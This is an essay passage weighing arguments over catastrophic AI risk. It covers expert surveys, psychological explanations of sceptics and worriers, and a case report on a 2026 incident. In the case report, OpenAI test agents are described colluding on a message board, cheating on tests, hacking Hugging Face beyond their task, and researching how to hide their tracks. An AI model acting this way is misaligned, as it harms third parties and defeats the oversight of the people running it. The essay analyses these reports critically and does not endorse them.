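| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
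| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Here too, the group that expected the most from existing methods, the safety researchers, was the most worried.

The experts also do not divide neatly into believers and deniers. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

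Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that people can switch off, while those in the second thought advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about the safety literature, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term.

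This is weak evidence for Field's explanation. Only 23% of the sample, about 26 people, knew the term well or fairly well, so the 15% is about four people. Perhaps ten of the 26 were safety researchers. If none of those ten agreed, then about a quarter of the remaining 16 did, and the gap shrinks considerably. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so the fear may come first. When Field had participants read a short text about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed.

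The sample is also a problem, because about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself. Of those who replied, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, but the abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it.

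Some researchers may know little about AI safety because they rarely work with people who study it. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. This fits Aaronson's description of two separate communities, but it doesn't show that they despise each other, as he also remarked. Specialists in most fields write mainly with their own colleagues, so it would help to compare these figures with those for two neighbouring fields that aren't in conflict.

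### Psychological explanations

Some critics of the dismissal explain it by the psychology of the people who make it. Singal attributes Bender and Hanna's low opinion of AI to moral outrage. Häggström asks why many AI ethics researchers reject existential risk when, in his experience, they give weak arguments or none. He offers three conjectures and calls them the most speculative part of his essay.

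First, speakers who often open their talks with jokes about the *Terminator* films may come to believe the whole subject is silly. Second, people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. Third, safety researchers may have made their cause seem remote by talking about the interests of people thousands or millions of years from now.

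Häggström's starting point is questionable, because people seldom prepare careful arguments against an idea they find absurd. A lack of good arguments therefore doesn't show that something else caused their opinion. The ABC poll also provides some evidence against the second conjecture, at least as an account of the wider public. In that poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, even though such ideas about privilege are more common among Democrats. Academics who study AI ethics may differ from ordinary Democrats, and a survey could ask them about both their politics and their view of the risk. Singal's explanation would need similar evidence, for example that people lower their estimates of what AI can do when they learn something bad about the company that made it.

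The same kind of explanation can apply to people who fear AI. DeBoer traces the excitement about AI to people's wish to live in important times. The philosopher Émile Torres links AI safety researchers to a group of futurist movements that, in Torres's view, share roots with eugenics. Häggström dismisses this approach as "grievance archaeology". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a more general tendency to detect intentions too readily. In one theory they discuss, this tendency evolved because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than the opposite error. Fluent language may trigger the same response, and the mind that people imagine may seem threatening.

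*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the related idea that human-like descriptions of AI distort how people see it. In the study, 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading articles about AI. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on their views, including whether they thought people might lose control of AI. A further group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. It is therefore doubtful that people fear AI mainly because journalists describe it as thinking, though years of such language might have an effect that one reading does not.

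## A case report: the dispute of July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In September, a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Critics who dismiss such warnings and people who agree with them argued about these two events for the rest of the year, so their articles show how each side handles the same facts.

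### The break-in and the resignation

OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July and gave three outside researchers access to its internal records. Two worked at METR, and the third was a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). On August 26 they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

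The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Newsbeast's Greek report *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* explains that some of them had received an impossible task by mistake. One agent left a message asking for help, others found it, and a shared message board developed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to cheat on the test, according to Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting. The week-long attack on Hugging Face involved 688 of OpenAI's agents. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of the test, but nearly all of those joined in anyway. CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents also did "extensive research" on covering their tracks.

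An agent's messages are poor evidence of how it reached a decision, but they are a good record of what the agents told each other, and the investigators did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of those exchanges. A single incident can show that agents are able to behave this way, but not how often they do, or whether these agents would have got out with OpenAI's usual safeguards on. OpenAI admitted serious security failings and called the incident a warning that capable agents could now get around technical controls, work together through unauthorised channels, and take dangerous actions that nobody had requested.

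On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts seen by 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he warned people not to underestimate the technology. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that "this is not a marketing stunt".

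Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the probability above 10% in the next decade. But he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", and he considered the risk from present models low. He worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems began to improve themselves. The break-in therefore wasn't an example of what he feared, although many readers connected the two.

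### What critics kept and what they gave up

Richard Seymour made the best-known case against the warnings in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin on September 16. The science writer Philip Ball had made a similar case two days earlier in The New World, a British weekly, with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Ball also wrote a longer essay in Prospect, so his two pieces aren't independent opinions. Norman Lewis criticised the panic in *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) for spiked, whose politics are very different from Jacobin's.

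Ioan Marc Jones wrote *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) for Pull the Plug, a British protest movement against the harms of AI. Truthout, a left-wing American news site, published the fullest version of the dismissal that autumn. David Futrelle took the other side in The Nation with *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026).

| Writer | Claims kept | Claims rejected or weakened | Account of the break-ins |
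|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour, Jacobin | Interest, fiction and distraction claims; part of the capability claim | That those who warn are lying | Programs did what OpenAI had set them up to do |
| Ball, The New World and Prospect | Fiction and distraction claims | That the warnings are purely cynical; that AI is useless | OpenAI had poor security |
| Lewis, spiked | Fiction claim | That AI is weak | Serious, but caused by human mistakes |
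| Jones, Pull the Plug | Interest and distraction claims | Much of the fiction claim | Not discussed |
| Truthout | All three, and the distraction claim | None | Real intrusions, but no superintelligence |
| Futrelle, The Nation | Distrust of the companies | Fiction claim | Agents escaped control, and more cases are likely |

The six writers show which parts of the dismissal people would still defend after the break-in, but they are too few to show how opinion changed in general. The capability claim had become the hardest to defend, and only Truthout's article makes it in full.

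According to that article, a model that answers "4" to "2+2=" isn't doing arithmetic, because it merely selects the most probable next character. But a model can do both. In Anthropic's experiment on addition, Claude worked out the sum, which made the right answer the most probable one.

The article also mentions that the security firm Wiz used AI tools from Google and OpenAI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the web. Hacking attempts surged once the flaws became public, and four European governments temporarily took official websites offline. This example is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will never do anything impressive. The article also calls AI systems "non-autonomous", but it describes OpenAI's agents as having bypassed the company's engineers.

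### Whether a program without goals can be dangerous

Seymour argues mainly against Nick Bostrom's theory that an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend would hide that goal, try to survive and gather resources. He answers that a language model is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, and has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers who talk about its "goals" are describing a regularity in its output, and that people who give such warnings mistake this description for a cause that could produce further goals.

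The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the program safe. A thermostat turns on the heating without wanting to be warm. If a program regularly takes steps that improve its score, people have to deal with those steps whether or not it has a goal. In July, agents stuck on a task looked for help, found ways around the rules, and studied how to hide what they had done. Those are the kinds of intermediate steps Bostrom's theory predicts.

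The incident also fits the theory less well in another way. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task by trying things whose results would help the others. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the reports don't describe them as trying to survive or gain power. Anyone who considers the break-in a small version of an AI takeover has to explain why agents that cheat on a test would seek control of anything else.

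Seymour also argues that a model does not persist over time. This is true of the model itself, since its weights stay the same from one use to the next. But the agents had a message board that kept what one agent learned for others to use.

Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's article, gives his reading of the break-in. OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened the safety restrictions to test what they could do, so the models did what OpenAI had prepared them to do. This fairly describes their ability to hack but doesn't explain their choice of target, since nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

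### Bad security or dangerous agents

Ball makes the argument about security most clearly. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball thinks the AI was not out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention".

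OpenAI's admissions support Mitchell's account, but poor security does not rule out dangerous agents. If a zoo leaves a cage open, the zoo is to blame, and the tiger is still dangerous. People who worry about losing control of AI worry partly that operators won't be paying attention. According to Adevărul, OpenAI's engineers took several days to realise that the AI had escaped their control.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. OpenAI could largely fix the problem with better containment if the only cause was a badly sealed test, but containment would not be enough if the agents tend to cheat whenever it helps them. Newsbeast reports that agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a protein database and another involving a spreadsheet, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities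 and motives of AI agents, thought this suggested that the bad behaviour might have a deeper cause.

The journalist Eoin Higgins went further than Ball. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argued that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server because nobody had restricted them properly, and that this was not "cheating" or "hacking". That claim is hard to reconcile with the messages in which agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. He also complained that the press accepts AI companies' versions of events too readily. This is more persuasive for the first month than after August 26, when reporters could use the outside investigation.

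Other critics objected mainly to the language people used. In a widely shared post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". Gary Marcus, in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), endorsed a reply by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth accepted that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies need much better ways to contain them, but he thought Patel's wording was dangerously misleading. His objection is compatible with all of the investigators' findings.

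Lewis's argument depends more on word choice. He follows Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who recommend that writers describe what software computes and attribute actions to the people who build and use it. He then argues that an agent that performs complex tasks independently, but on human instructions, can't be breaking free of human control. But employees also work independently on instructions, and some exceed them. We have to examine an agent's conduct to tell whether it has done the same, whatever words we use to describe it.

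Futrelle drew the opposite lesson from the same summer, comparing the incidents to cockroaches because someone who sees one usually has more. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta reported one case. OpenAI then acknowledged break-ins at a German wiki and at RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry uses, though it called its agents' actions there "benign".

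The comparison is reasonable for undisclosed incidents, since several came to light only after people started looking. For the same reason, the growing number of reports doesn't show that incidents were becoming more common. Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had seen the records, so her alarm deserves attention, but no scale exists for measuring such a percentage.

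### Sincere people and round numbers

After Coxon's resignation, even hostile critics mostly stopped accusing individual researchers of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Ball thinks both acted in good faith. Seymour's "sales pitch" must therefore be an effect of the warnings, though not necessarily one that anyone planned. He argues that the danger serves to justify building AI, because careful companies claim that careless ones will otherwise build it first. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in almost the same way and called it a gamble. Coxon and Seymour agree about how the companies justify themselves but disagree about whether the danger is real.

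Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* was less generous. It said that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity." It allowed that some alarmed people inside the industry may believe their warnings, but claimed that these insiders overwhelmingly do not want to halt or slow AI and instead want the public to accept it as inevitable. That claim was wrong about Coxon, whose resignation had prompted the essay. He had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

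Ball's better objection is that journalists rarely asked for reasons. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball thought anyone could have made up such a story without inside knowledge. Ball also complained that Hubinger's 10% seemed unsupported. A personal probability can be a useful summary of someone's reasons, but readers can't judge it without knowing those reasons, and a series of posts rarely has room for them. Readers also need reasons from critics who imply that the probability is close to zero.

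Jones shares the complaint about round numbers, and he suspects that companies call for regulation to keep out rivals or to prepare for a sale of shares. He lists past alarms about jobs and loss of control and writes that "none of that has come to pass", although hundreds of agents had escaped their test in July. But he accepts much of what the companies warn about. Later in the article he calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and gives the examples of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

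### From conscious AI to competent AI

Several critics now accept that AI is capable but still reject the step from a capable tool to a machine that kills everyone. Lewis credits AI with "extraordinary computational power". Ball praises Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and warns that AI could cause havoc in the hands of malicious people. Seymour's list of real dangers includes sabotage and attacks on infrastructure, which implies that AI is capable enough to make them a serious threat.

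Two columns on TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, may show a change of mind. The September column argued that language models cannot reason and have no mind or mental model of the world. It described the break-in as a "simulation of thought copying hacker games" combined with terrible security. It suggested that the executives were calling for a slowdown because their companies were "running out of road" and regulation would keep out new competitors.

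The TechCentral.ie columnist writing in December was still unconvinced that a superintelligence would wipe out life on Earth, but wrote that the danger to take seriously "isn't conscious AI so much as competent one", and that competent AI appeared to exist already. Companies had found that doom sells, the columnist added, but this doesn't make every prediction propaganda, and people like Geoffrey Hinton were unlikely "to just be having a bad day".

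The tone and the love of philosophical asides are similar, but it isn't certain that the same person wrote both columns. If one person did, the change is smaller than it first appears, because in September the columnist already called language models "surprisingly useful", believed Coxon's fear was genuine and worried about poor security. By December the columnist was also willing to attribute the warnings to the companies' need for money.

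The same caution applies to magazines. In Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans had quoted an earlier article in The Nation that said AI "knows" things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Futrelle's article in The Nation is very different, but a magazine can publish different writers without anyone changing their mind.

Jacobin published three positions on AI in 16 days. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published before Seymour's article, argued that AI poses existential risks and that managing them means confronting the industry's power. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published after Seymour's, put present harms first and treated exaggerated claims about AI as a danger in themselves, because they encourage its use in war and health care.

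### A warning nobody outside could check

A warning about encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, prompted the December column. Some common methods work because a computer can easily multiply two very large prime numbers but cannot, in any practical amount of time, work out which two primes produced a given result. Experts had expected quantum computers to solve this problem, perhaps in the 2030s, and had developed "post-quantum" methods to replace the old ones. Gongora's *Digital security* explains the new worry that AI might find a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers.

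On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use (Associated Press, *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems*, 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then urged organisations to adopt post-quantum methods as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had attended a briefing and it was "a big deal", but he could not give details.

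The government's statements seemed to conflict. The NSA called the threat "significant" in one statement, but in another, issued with two other government bodies, it described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. Reuters could not reconcile the two, according to iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*. They may be compatible, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit would still be a reason to change systems quickly.

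Anthropic had published one discovery two days earlier, a theoretical advance against some post-quantum methods. Using it would still require an extraordinarily powerful quantum computer. A more serious secret discovery remains speculation, and Tom's Guide's *Are your iPhone messages and bank accounts still safe?* found no public evidence that AI has broadly broken everyday encryption. Outsiders can't check a discovery that companies keep secret, so the episode is weak evidence of AI's abilities. The interest claim doesn't explain the episode well either. AI companies may like to appear powerful, but the NSA has no AI model to sell, and several of the eight companies compete with each other.

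In *Why do AI companies always make their breakthroughs our problem?*, Guyatt, LBC's technology correspondent, criticised the companies without doubting the technology. He compared them to a locksmith who sells a device that opens every door and then tells people to change their locks. He praised them for apparently informing governments first but asked whether they would pay for the new locks. His complaint only makes sense if AI can do what the companies say. In LBC's *'Do not ignore this'*, a British minister said that nobody in the government was underestimating the warning.

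### Joint demands and refusals

On the day of the encryption warning, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he quoted Hubinger and warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He also spoke about lost jobs, privacy, children and political spending by "Big Tech oligarchs". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* adds that he cited votes in 46 of 47 communities to halt or limit new data centres.

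Sanders turned the claim about corporate interests against people who dismiss the danger. He argued that critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust "the decency, the honesty" of the billionaires who own the AI companies (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). This is a good answer to anyone who wants companies to regulate themselves, but it doesn't answer critics like Seymour, who trusts the billionaires no more than Sanders does and so distrusts their talk of extinction.

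Some of the coverage exaggerated the danger signs. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* more accurately described Anthropic's announcement as a delay in training its next model.

Sanders's proposals combine the aims of two groups that had long distrusted each other. He has introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause work on other advanced systems until there are safety rules. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, he has also proposed public ownership in AI and, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a moratorium on data centres. A moratorium appeals to residents worried about their electricity and water, and would also slow the companies that worry people like Coxon.

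On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in the week after Coxon's resignation, the writer Jasmine Sun described how the groups came together. She said the left had seen AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the executives, and some safety researchers had doubted whether they should work with Sanders or with the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Public anger about data centres then coincided with the news about Hugging Face. Sun gave Sanders much of the credit for persuading the left that the risk was not a marketing trick. This is one observer's impression, but Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, did appear on Carlson's programme.

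By then, safety campaigners had adopted the methods of other protest movements. They marched on the headquarters of AI companies to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if all the others did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls these marches slightly surreal because some of the executives had already hinted that they agreed. Executives rarely agree with people protesting against corporate greed.

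Other critics refused to join. Bender and Hanna had already mocked Sanders in May, with the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal as their guest. In September Ball called him "hapless" for arguing that only a "moron" would ignore the experts. The disagreement is partly about who counts as an expert. Sanders listens to the people who invented and built the technology. Bender told Prospect that countering the power of technology companies requires "many different kinds of expertise". Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject. Engineers know more than most people about what models can do, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether a new technology will cause human extinction.

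The refusal also concerns what the laws should cover. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that regulators who build rules around a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology that already exists. Ball wants urgent laws to address fraud, deepfakes and stolen copyright, which Sanders's pause alone would do little about. A requirement to open models and training data to inspection might suit both groups better. Jones wants it so that citizens can make informed decisions, and Coxon has asked researchers not to train a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.
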